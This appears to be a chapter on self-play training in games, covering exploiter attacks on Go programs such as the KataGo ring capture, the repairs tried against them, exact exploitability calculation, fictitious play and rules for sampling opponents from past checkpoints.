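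Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against a chess program. It beat a version trained on 50,000 batches of positions but failed against versions trained on 100,000 or more. They suspect that the exploiter lost every early game and so had nothing to learn from. The failure doesn't show that the program was close to perfect, because it was also unable to beat Stockfish above level 5.

The bound also depends on how much training the exploiter gets. In Go, giving the target more time to search made the exploit take much longer to find, so a tester who stopped early would have called the target safe. Looking for exploits took 68 of Google's specialised AI chips running for a day, far more computing power than most testers have.

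An exploiter that scores well below 50% against a frozen policy has done worse than a copy of that policy would, since a copy would score 50% when both players take each seat equally often. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) gave exploiters 400 updates against policies that had trained for 1,000. In Connect Four, the exploiter won 79% of games against a policy from plain self-play and only 43% against the most robust policy. The difference is useful for comparing the two policies, but the 43% probably also means that the exploiter needed more training. On a large Hex board, exploiters won about 90% or more against every method's policy, so the test could not rank the policies. Savcı also warns that in games without a definite winner, a policy can look robust simply by playing passively.

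### Calculating exploitability exactly

If the policy is frozen, a tester can work backwards from the end of the game to find the best reply in every information set. This works even with hidden information because the tester knows how often the policy reaches each hidden state.

For years, researchers mostly calculated exact exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. Doing well in these games means learning precise probabilities for a few situations that recur constantly, whereas a large game requires good play in situations the learner has never seen. In 2025 Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, a software package that calculates exact exploitability for five larger games, which have between 6 million and 27 million information sets. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex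 in which players can't see each other's moves.

The package first converts the policy into the probability of each sequence of the player's own actions. This form is about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. The package then combines these probabilities with the payoffs to get the value of each sequence for a responder, and picks the responder's best actions, working backwards from the end of the game. The payoff table would be too large to store, so the package generates its entries as needed. It divides the 81 pairs of opening moves among processor threads.

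On a 24-core machine with 256 GB of memory, the calculation takes 11 seconds for Liar's Dice, 27 for each tic-tac-toe game and 47 for each Hex game. OpenSpiel, the standard research library, ran out of memory on all five games. The calculation is fast enough to repeat on checkpoints throughout training, and Rudolph and colleagues used the package to compare learning methods over 7,000 training runs.

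Low exploitability in one game doesn't rule out the method failing in another that is too large to check. No-limit poker between two players, for example, has about $10^{160}$ decision points. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) took a common middle course in *Student of Games*, measuring exploitability in small games and relying on matches in chess, Go and full-size poker. Exact exploitability would be of little use in chess even if someone could calculate it because, as Timbers and colleagues note, a strong player who loses to one clever line is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also asking how much training an exploiter needs.

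### Checking a claim of superhuman play

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program Solly reached elite human level in small versions of Liar's Poker, a bidding game that involves bluffing. Solly played 100 hands against experienced former Wall Street players in each of three formats and won 48%, 55% and 54%. In the three-player format it gained 0.17 units a hand, with a standard error of 0.15, which is consistent with either a modest advantage or none. The evidence better supports calling Solly comparable to experts than superior to them. Dewey and colleagues were more careful in testing whether Solly could be exploited. They trained a separate exploiter for each seat, stated the budget of a million steps, tried a larger network without finding a better exploit, and called the result a lower bound on Solly's exploitability.

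Someone judging a similar claim can ask:

- Who were the opponents, and did any of them help to train the program or to select the final version?
- How many games did they play? With 100 games and no draws, the 95% margin is about ten percentage points either way.
- Did the tested version have the same thinking time, and the same amount of randomness in its moves, as the version the claim describes?
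- Could the humans study the program and play it repeatedly? One regular opponent of Yu's program cut its win rate from 27 games in 36 to 21 in 36, though another regular did not improve.
- Do the Elo ratings include outsiders and separately trained runs, or only the program's own checkpoints?
- Did anyone train an exploiter against the final version, with what budget, and did that exploiter at least reach 50%?

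## Finding and repairing a weakness: Go programs beaten by weak players

KataGo, an open-source Go program created by David Wu, plays far better than any human in ordinary games. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though most amateurs could beat that opponent. Both players in Go see the whole board, so hidden information can't explain these losses.

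KataGo learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, with a network that guides a search and learns from the search's choices. The network also learns to predict other things, such as which player will own each point of the board, because this speeds up learning. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked dates from mid-2022 and had learned from about 57 million games. They estimate that its training would take at least 15,900 days on a single V100, a graphics chip common in data centres.

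KataGo's strength depends on its *visits*, the number of positions its search examines before each move. With no search it plays like a weak professional, and above about 128 visits it is stronger than any human.

### Training an exploiter against KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an exploiter, which they call an adversary, against it. The exploiter's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started from random weights. The exploiter could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the weights. They stored only the exploiter's own moves as training data, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

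The exploiter first trained against an early KataGo checkpoint, so that it would not lose every game, and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the final network playing without search, the researchers kept increasing KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

The exploiter also needed a different kind of search. When it is the program's own turn, an AlphaZero-style search explores the move $c$ with the highest value of

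$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate of the positions explored after $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the network gives to $c$. $N$ is the number of positions explored so far from the current position, $N(c)$ is the number explored after $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good, and the second favours plausible moves that the search has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, still using the program's own network. That makes sense when the opponent is a copy, but an exploiter that searched this way would prepare for an opponent like itself. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search so that, on KataGo's turns, it picks a move at random according to the probabilities that KataGo's network gives.

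This is an exact model of KataGo only when KataGo plays without search. Against a searching KataGo, the exploiter sometimes delayed a winning capture because its model did not predict that KataGo would defend. Running KataGo's full search inside the exploiter's search would fix this, but it would multiply the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

The first exploiter won by getting KataGo to pass while the automatic scoring still favoured the exploiter, much as the exploiter of Timbers and colleagues had done with another Go program. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but failed once KataGo used 32 visits. The researchers then added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games. But passing is sometimes the best move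 in Go, and another exploiter learned to create positions in which KataGo had to make a move that lost it a group of stones.

The researchers then trained a new exploiter against KataGo with the rule in place. This took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. It also beat the original KataGo, without the passing rule:

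| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the gap between them could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large for that. More search helps KataGo, but it is not a practical defence because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

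### Capturing a ring

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and an opponent who fills the last liberty removes the whole group from the board.

Wang and colleagues describe one typical game, in which KataGo had 1,600 visits a move. The exploiter opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the exploiter began a small group in one quarter of the board that looked almost certain to be captured. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined into a ring. From move 74, the exploiter slowly built a wall outside the ring, trapping the ring between enemy stones on both sides.

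Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere. After that the ring could not escape, and it was so large that losing it outweighed KataGo's big lead on the rest of the board. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% until shortly before the end, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

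The plan works only if the opponent leaves the ring in danger. A human sees the threat, captures the small group inside the ring, and is then far ahead because the exploiter has given away so much of the board. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the exploiter. The researchers also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The exploiter's search still modeled its human opponents as KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a more accurate model would have helped much.

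The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the exploiter, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers had expected very strong Go players to fit a single ranking. A similar reversal appeared among KataGo's own checkpoints. At one stage of training, the exploiter was consistently beating the latest checkpoint, while its results against a much weaker early checkpoint were getting worse. Neither checkpoint used search. A Go expert on the team suspects that the early checkpoint plays more defensive moves when it is ahead, as beginners do, and that some of these moves save the threatened group by accident.

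Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the attack from the exploiter's game records and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest bot on the KGS Go server at the time, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. The attack also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program, when each had 100,000 visits a move. Other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

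The trained exploiter did worse against other programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves. Even these few wins are remarkable for a player that loses to novices. A whole family of programs evidently has the weakness, and a person who understands it can adapt the plan to each program better than the exploiter can.

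### Why KataGo misjudges rings

One explanation is that large rings rarely appear in ordinary games, so self-play gives the network few examples. Playing against a copy also makes the error harder to correct, as with the undefended knight in plain self-play. If both copies evaluate an endangered ring as safe, the ring survives and the result of the game never corrects the network's estimate.

Search corrects the mistake only if it looks ahead as far as the capture, because otherwise it relies on the same faulty estimates. The exploiter learned to take advantage of this limit. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games the exploiter won against weaker search, and 8.4 moves before it in games won against 10 million visits. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five losing positions from games at 1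 million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

Wu has proposed a more specific explanation. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so facts about a group travel along it step by step. In a ring-shaped group, a count of liberties could travel back to where it started, and the network might then count the same liberties again. The ring would seem to have far more liberties than it has.

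Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this by comparing pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones breaks the ring without changing who is ahead or how many liberties any group has. KataGo evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few channels of one layer, and later training on ring positions changed those same channels. This shows that the ring shape itself matters, but not that the network counts liberties twice.

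Both explanations could be true, since training would not correct a counting method that fails on rings if rings hardly ever occur. But they suggest different repairs. If the only problem is too few examples, adding ring positions should fix it. If the network's method fails on rings in general, more examples may teach it to handle particular rings but not others. If convolution causes the failure, a different kind of network should do better.

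### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

Wu tried the first repair in December 2022, starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions that Wu had selected by hand from the exploiter's games. Wu also added contrasting versions in which the same group had a different number of liberties. This is a form of *adversarial training*, in which a learner practises against attacks to learn to answer them.

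The repair worked against the original exploiter, which won none of its 50 games against KataGo's May 2023 network playing with 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks. After this training, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits a move. It still won by capturing rings, though in one published game the ring had moved from the corner to the side of the board. Its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%, so the training that improved its play against the newer network had made it weaker against the older one.

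Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received more than twice as much of this training. They continued training the May 2023 exploiter, updating its KataGo opponent as new networks came out. The resulting exploiter won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

A second exploiter found a different weakness. In certain positions, KataGo offers two stones for capture and then needs to take one stone back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The exploiter won 91% of games this way at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more. KataGo's network receives information about which moves the repetition rule forbids, so missing input does not explain this mistake.

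Wu added positions from both attacks in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the first exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the second exploiter's at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 exploiter for 293 more GPU-days against the May 2024 network. It learned to build a bigger, more elongated ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

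A human would defend against all these rings the same way, by capturing the group inside. KataGo learned to answer the rings it had seen in training, but not a rule that covered new ones. A much larger set of examples might eventually teach it one, since rings vary in size, shape and surroundings, and Wu's additions were used in only a few tenths of a percent of games.

### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

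Tseng and colleagues also tried to automate the process. Starting from the 2022 network and its exploiter, they alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest exploiter and training the exploiter to beat the repaired KataGo. In the defence rounds, 18% of the games were against the frozen exploiter and the rest were ordinary self-play, to preserve KataGo's general skill. After nine rounds, the defences had used 282 GPU-days and the attacks 5,114.

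In each defence, the repaired network, playing with 256 visits, soon won over 95% of its games against the exploiter it had trained on, and it kept beating the exploiters from earlier rounds. But the ninth exploiter, trained after the last defence, won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The researchers then trained two exploiters that had not taken part in the nine rounds. These won 81% and 91% of games against the final network at 512 visits a move, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore made the network harder to attack, at least for exploiters with a different starting point, but they also made it weaker in normal play. The original 2022 network won 66% of games against the repaired one when both used 4,096 visits a move.

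### Changing the network

To test whether convolution caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network in which every part of the board can exchange information with every other part within a single layer. It learned from its own self-play games, not KataGo's. After 563 GPU-days it played at about the level of top humans when given 32,768 visits a move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

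The original exploiter, which had never played this transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against it, the exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness, although a much larger transformer might do better.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause, because playing only against an opponent with the same habits discourages exploration. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate self-play from other features the two programs share, such as learning with a deep network. A clearer test would train the same network against a varied set of opponents and check whether it still misjudged rings.

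The table shows the best reported result for a ring attack on each network at 4,096 visits, and a result with much more search. Compute is the total used to train the exploiter, including its earlier versions, as a share of the total used to train the target. Tseng and colleagues put the first exploiter at 10% instead of 14% because they estimate that KataGo's training took longer.

| Target | Repair | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search | Compute |
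|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More ring positions | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine-round network | Repeated attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Different network | – | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

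The exploiters had different amounts of training and different starting points, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo became easier to attack. Wang and colleagues stopped the May 2023 attack to meet a conference deadline while its win rate was still climbing. Most of the 467% is compute used to train the original exploiter. The extra training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 used to train the transformer itself.

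### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Volunteers continue to supply the computing power for KataGo's training. According to the KataGo project's site, the project began adding larger networks to the run in May 2024 and published its first release to support transformers in July 2026. On 25 August 2026, it added the first transformer networks to the main run and began switching self-play to them. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models, and expects further gains once it fixes some training problems.

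It is unclear whether KataGo's current networks still lose to ring attacks after these changes, because tests of newly trained exploiters against networks later than May 2024 are hard to find. The site's Elo ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which the project warns may slightly inflate them, and they would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share. The transformer experiment also suggests that changing the type of network is not enough on its own, although that transformer had only a small fraction of the training that KataGo's networks receive.

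### What a repair has to show

A repair has to withstand a new exploiter trained against the repaired network. Every repair here stopped the old exploiter, but that did little to predict how it would do against the next one. The new exploiter should be trained with a stated compute budget and from several different starting points. Tseng and colleagues' two fresh attacks on the nine-round network won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. From those results alone, they might have called the network safe, but the exploiter that continued from the earlier rounds won 59%.

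Training time also matters, because progress can be sudden. The original exploiter improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against deep search.

No finite test can rule out every attack, so it is more useful to measure how much compute a successful attack takes. Tseng and colleagues define this as the least training compute an exploiter needs to reach a chosen win rate without using more compute per move than its target. For a 50% win rate, this can't exceed the compute used to train the target, because repeating that training would produce an equal player. A repair that raised the compute needed close to this limit would be a success, even if some attack remained possible. At 4,096 visits, three of the four repaired KataGo networks lost more than half their games to exploiters trained with 9% to 26% of the networks' own training compute. The fourth,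 from May 2023, lost 47% of its games to an exploiter trained with 13%.

There was some progress by this measure. Extrapolating from their results, Wang and colleagues guess that an attack would need about 10,000 GPU-days to reach a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. An attack on the 2022 network reached 94% with about 1,200 GPU-days. The later attack on the May 2024 network reached 75% with much less compute, which shows how uncertain such guesses are.

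Extra search should also help the repaired program against the attack about as much as it helps against an ordinary opponent. The program should stop making game-losing mistakes that an average human player would avoid, and it has to keep its strength in normal games. The nine-round network fell short of all three requirements.

Adding examples after each attack also means that KataGo can practise against a weakness only after someone has found it. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing more efficient methods of finding many different attacks, and training against a varied population of opponents from the start.

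## Training against older checkpoints and fixed engines

The easiest way to vary a learner's opponents is to use its own older checkpoints, which a training run saves anyway. The next easiest is to use *fixed engines*, programs that play but don't learn. Both make the learner's opponent harder to predict, but games against poor opponents take the place of games against better ones.

### Fictitious play

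The theory behind practising against one's own past dates from 1951, when the mathematician George Brown proposed *fictitious play*. In every round, each player plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies.

In rock-paper-scissors, one learner can take both seats and answer the average of its own past moves. Suppose it opens with rock, and settles ties by choosing the move it has played least:

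| Round | Move | Rock–paper–scissors so far | Best reply to the record | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1–0–0 | Paper | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1–1–0 | Paper | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1–2–0 | Paper or scissors | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1–2–1 | Scissors | 0.25 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1–2–2 | Scissors | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1–2–3 | Rock or scissors | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | 2–2–3 | Rock | 0.14 |
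| 9 | Rock | 4–2–3 | Rock or paper | 0.11 |

The learner still cycles from rock to paper to scissors, but the average of its moves gets steadily harder to exploit. After 18 rounds it has played 7 rocks, 5 papers and 6 scissors, with an exploitability of 0.06. The speed depends on details such as how it chooses between moves that are tied for best. If it keeps its current move whenever that move is tied for best, it plays three papers, then six scissors, then nine rocks, and its exploitability after 18 rounds is still 0.17.

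A learner that answered only its latest move would also play each option a third of the time, since it would cycle evenly through them. This matches the equilibrium only because every win is worth the same. If rock's win over scissors were worth two points and the other wins one, the equilibrium would be 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. The learner would still play each option a third of the time, so an opponent who always played rock would gain a third of a point per round against its average strategy, however long it trained. Fictitious play settles on the right proportions because it takes the larger payoff into account in every reply.

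Robinson's theorem shows that the average over rounds converges, but each round's move is still completely predictable, with an exploitability of 1. Most self-play systems train the newest network against older ones and then release the newest network, which corresponds to a single round's move. To play the average, one could keep every checkpoint and pick one at random before each game. Another option is to train a second network to imitate the past policies. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the approach of neural fictitious self-play, a 2016 method. Averaging the network's weights is a substitute that takes fewer resources, and the agent discussed later for the strategy game Generals.io uses it.

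The theorem also assumes an exact best response in every round, whereas a real learner makes a few imperfect updates. It does not cover games with more than two players. Rho and colleagues say they follow the central idea of fictitious play without implementing it exactly, which also describes most of the systems below.

### Rules for choosing a checkpoint

Let the opponent pool hold checkpoints 1 to $K$, with $K$ the newest, and let $\rho(k)$ be the probability that the next game is against checkpoint $k$. The simplest rule is closest to fictitious play and treats the whole past equally:

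$$\rho(k)=\frac{1}{K}$$

Its drawback grows with the pool. With 100 checkpoints, the newest one appears in 1% of games, and many of the others may be beginners. One remedy is to sample only from the latest $w$ checkpoints:

$$\rho(k)=\frac{1}{w}\ \text{ for } k>K-w,\qquad \rho(k)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Another is to reserve a fixed share $p$ of the games for the newest checkpoint and spread the rest evenly:

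$$\rho(K)=p,\qquad \rho(k)=\frac{1-p}{K-1}\ \text{ for } k<K$$

Rho and colleagues used this rule, with $p$ between 0.6 and 0.8, to train simulated robots to wrestle, fence, box and play air hockey. A larger $p$ keeps the opponents strong but makes them less varied. They included old checkpoints because an opponent that changes with every update gives the learner a constantly moving target. The pool changed only once every 2,000 updates.

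*Prioritised* sampling replaces age with results. If $x_k$ is the learner's recent win rate against checkpoint $k$, then

$$\rho(k)=\frac{f(x_k)}{\sum_j f(x_j)},\qquad f(x)=(1-x)^2$$

so most games go to the opponents that still beat the learner. The method comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which used it inside a larger league of opponents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, use a gentler version, in which $f_k$ is the learner's failure rate against checkpoint $k$, averaged with more weight on recent games:

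$$\rho(k)=(1-\varepsilon)\frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}+\frac{\varepsilon}{K},\qquad \varepsilon=0.1$$

The last term gives every checkpoint a few games, which keeps its failure rate up to date.

Suppose a pool has four checkpoints, and the learner wins 95%, 80%, 60% and 50% of its games against them, from oldest to newest. The rules then divide the games as follows:

| Rule | Oldest | Second | Third | Newest |
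|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Latest two only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% for the newest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Prioritised, $(1-x)^2$ | 1% | 9% | 35% | 55% |
| Prioritised, with a minimum share | 6% | 18% | 34% | 42% |

Suppose the learner forgets how to beat the oldest checkpoint, and its win rate against that checkpoint drops from 95% to 30%. Under the squared rule, the checkpoint's share jumps from 1% to 52%, and training concentrates on the lost skill until it returns. No other rule in the table reacts as strongly, and the first three don't react at all. However, the squared rule relies on recorded win rates, and at a 1% share the learner may play the oldest checkpoint so rarely that the recorded rate is long out of date.

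Win rate isn't always the right measure for choosing opponents. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz simulated three drones with nets chasing a fourth, and any of them could crash. To limit how often the pursuers practised against evaders that flew into the ground, they scored an evader's crash as a full success for the pursuers, so evaders that often crashed got few games. A quick catch scored nearly as much, and a slow one less.

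Playing against old checkpoints also reduces the usable training data, because the learner can normally train on a current copy's moves but not on a frozen checkpoint's. In a two-player game, if a share $q$ of the games is against checkpoints, the usable fraction of all moves is $1-q/2$, which is 90% for $q=0.2$ and 50% for $q=1$. In a four-player game, if the learner faces three frozen opponents in that share of games, the fraction is $1-3q/4$, which falls to 25% for $q=1$. Each different opponent also takes up memory on the graphics processor. Rho and colleagues ran 4,096 games in parallel, but had to divide them into ten groups that each shared one opponent.

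### From AlphaGo to OpenAI Five

The original AlphaGo, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2016, first learned from human games and then trained by self-play. In each self-play game, the current network played a randomly chosen earlier version of itself from a pool that gained a new version every 500 updates. The DeepMind team chose opponents this way to keep the network from overfitting to its current self.

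AlphaGo Zero dropped the pool and generated all its training games with the best version so far, to get games of the highest available quality. A new network replaced that champion only if it won 55% of the games in a test match between them. A network no better than the champion would pass by luck only about 2% of the time, but the test doesn't prevent loops. In rock-paper-scissors, paper would beat the champion rock, scissors would then beat paper, rock would beat scissors, and every challenger would pass with a perfect score.

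In AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues removed the match as well, so they no longer had to wait for an iteration to finish. AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40 in Go. This shows that a strong Go program can do without the match, but not that removing it helped, because AlphaZero also treated the symmetries of the board differently and generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips.

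These choices suit Go and chess better than many other games because a player who improves at Go or chess usually improves against nearly everyone, as the transitive part of Balduzzi and colleagues' decomposition describes. AlphaZero's search also tries many replies that its own network would seldom choose. The ring attack on KataGo shows that a strong player can still lose to particular opponents.

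Training against older versions can also keep one of two learners from falling too far behind the other. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained pairs of simulated robots against each other in games such as wrestling, football and *Run to Goal*, in which each robot tries to reach the far side first. When each robot always met the other's latest version, one often got ahead early and the other never recovered. Playing against randomly chosen older versions gave the weaker robot opponents it could beat and made training more stable. The method sampled opponents evenly from a window that could cover the whole history, only its more recent part, or just the latest version. This imbalance can arise even if the learners don't cycle through strategies or forget old ones, and a single network playing both sides of a symmetrical game can't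 suffer from it in the same way.

According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five, a program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. OpenAI's researchers wanted to avoid what they call "strategy collapse", in which the agent forgets how to face a wide range of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its immediate predecessor. Every ten iterations they added the current agent to the pool of past versions, with a quality score equal to the highest already there. When the learner beat a past version, that version's score fell and the learner met it less often. When the past version won, its score stayed the same.

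By the formula above, OpenAI Five lost only a tenth of its usable moves by playing 20% of its games against older checkpoints. That is a small loss for protection against cyclic strategies in a game with hidden information and many possible strategies. OpenAI's researchers cite Balduzzi and colleagues on cycles in such games, so their choice of 20% for Dota doesn't really conflict with DeepMind's choice of none for chess.

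### Two tests with drones

Two studies from 2026 compare the sampling rules directly, in similar tasks, and come to different conclusions.

Gavin and Bronz gave half of each team's games to the latest opponent and half to prioritised sampling from the pool. They added a checkpoint only when it did well enough against the whole existing pool. For comparison, they trained one set of pursuers against only the latest evader and another against only a scripted evader, which simply moves away from pursuers and walls. Each figure below is the share of 10,000 simulated chases in which the pursuers caught the evader:

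| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained on latest only | Evader trained on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader only | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Latest evader only | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Latest evader and pool | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The pursuers that practised only against the scripted evader were the worst of the three at catching it. Against the strongest evader, they crashed in 84% of chases. Specialising worked better for the evader. The one that trained only against scripted pursuers escaped them 93.9% of the time, nearly as often as the pool-trained evader (96.6%). But when the pursuers used a better guidance method, it escaped 11.7% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the pool-trained evader. These figures are precise for these particular policies because there were many chases, but they don't measure how much another training run would have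 differed.

Tang and colleagues studied one drone trying to keep another in view. They compared training against only the latest opponent, against uniformly sampled past opponents, and against prioritised past opponents. Training against frozen opponents usually gives learners less data, so they gave the two methods that use past opponents twice as many simulated arenas. Each learner then received the same 131,072 decisions per update. After 30,000 updates, training against the latest opponent gave the best average result for both roles, with the three groups of learned opponents weighted equally.

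The pursuers that led in that average did not lead against every group of evaders. The latest-only pursuers led against latest-only evaders, but the prioritised pursuers led against the other two groups. Each method had only two training runs, so half of the pairings between latest-only pursuers and latest-only evaders matched agents that had trained together. The Laser Tag experiments showed that the scores of such pairs can fail to carry over to agents that haven't trained together.

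Evaders trained against past checkpoints did better against a simple scripted pursuer than evaders trained only against the latest opponent. The scripted pursuer kept the latest-only evaders in view 12.3% of the time, compared with 6.1% for evaders trained with uniform sampling and 5.3% for those trained with prioritised sampling. The latest-only evaders had got worse during training, because after 2,000 updates the scripted pursuer saw them only 4.0% of the time. Latest-only pursuers declined too. In both runs, their success rate against an evader frozen at 10,000 updates peaked at that point and then fell by the end, from 73% to 54% in one run and from 71% to 43% in the other. They were getting worse at chasing a past evader while improving against the current one, which is the pattern that old checkpoints are meant to prevent.

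The choice of opponents may explain the remaining difference in the studies' results. Gavin and Bronz kept the latest opponent in half of the games, whereas Tang and colleagues' two alternatives trained only against frozen checkpoints. A learner that never plays its strongest current rival may do worse in the kind of contest that most of Tang and colleagues' tests measure. This is a guess, because neither study tried to separate the effect of the opponent mixture from the other differences between them.

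### The Big 2 experiment

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* compares current copies, old checkpoints and a fixed engine as opponents in the same game. Big 2 is a card game for four players, who each get 13 cards and take turns to beat the combination on the table or pass, until someone runs out of cards. Aalok Patwa, who ran the study, wrote three simple engines to test the learners. *Random* picks any legal play. *Greedy* plays the weakest legal combination. *Smart* weighs each play by rules of thumb, such as keeping pairs together, saving the twos (the highest cards) and getting rid of many cards at once. *Smart* always makes the same choice in the same situation.

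Every learner trained on 5,000 batches of 64 games, or 320,000 games. One group played only against their current copies, a second against a mix of current copies and earlier checkpoints, and a third only against Smart. Each finished learner then played 1,000 games against each engine, with the engine in the other three seats, so a learner as strong as the engine would win 25% on average. Patwa ran the experiment with both PPO and Monte Carlo Q, which learns to predict the final score after each possible play and picks the play with the highest prediction.

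| Method | Training opponent | vs Random | vs Greedy | vs Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current copy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Current copy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

The last column shows that, surprisingly, the learner trained only against Smart won fewer games against Smart than a learner that had never played against it. Patwa points out that this shouldn't happen with enough training. In the limit, a learner that practises only against one fixed engine should find the best response to it.

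Patwa's explanation is that Smart always plays towards the situations its rules prefer, so the learner sees a narrow range of positions and choices. Current copies are weak when the learner is weak and get stronger along with it, so the games keep exposing mistakes that still matter. Checkpoints add variety, but the learner already beats some of them, and spending time on an old copy's mistakes leaves the learner less time to fix its own.

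A simpler explanation, the amount of training data, could account for much of the gap. The learner trains on all four players' decisions when the current copy fills every seat, but on only one player's when Smart fills the other three. Both learners played the same number of games, so the Smart-only learner got only about a quarter as many training examples. The experiment doesn't show which learner would be ahead if the Smart-only learner played four times as many games to catch up on data. The extra data is a real practical advantage of self-play, because a game takes about as much computation to simulate whoever is playing, but it is separate from any advantage of choosing a better opponent.

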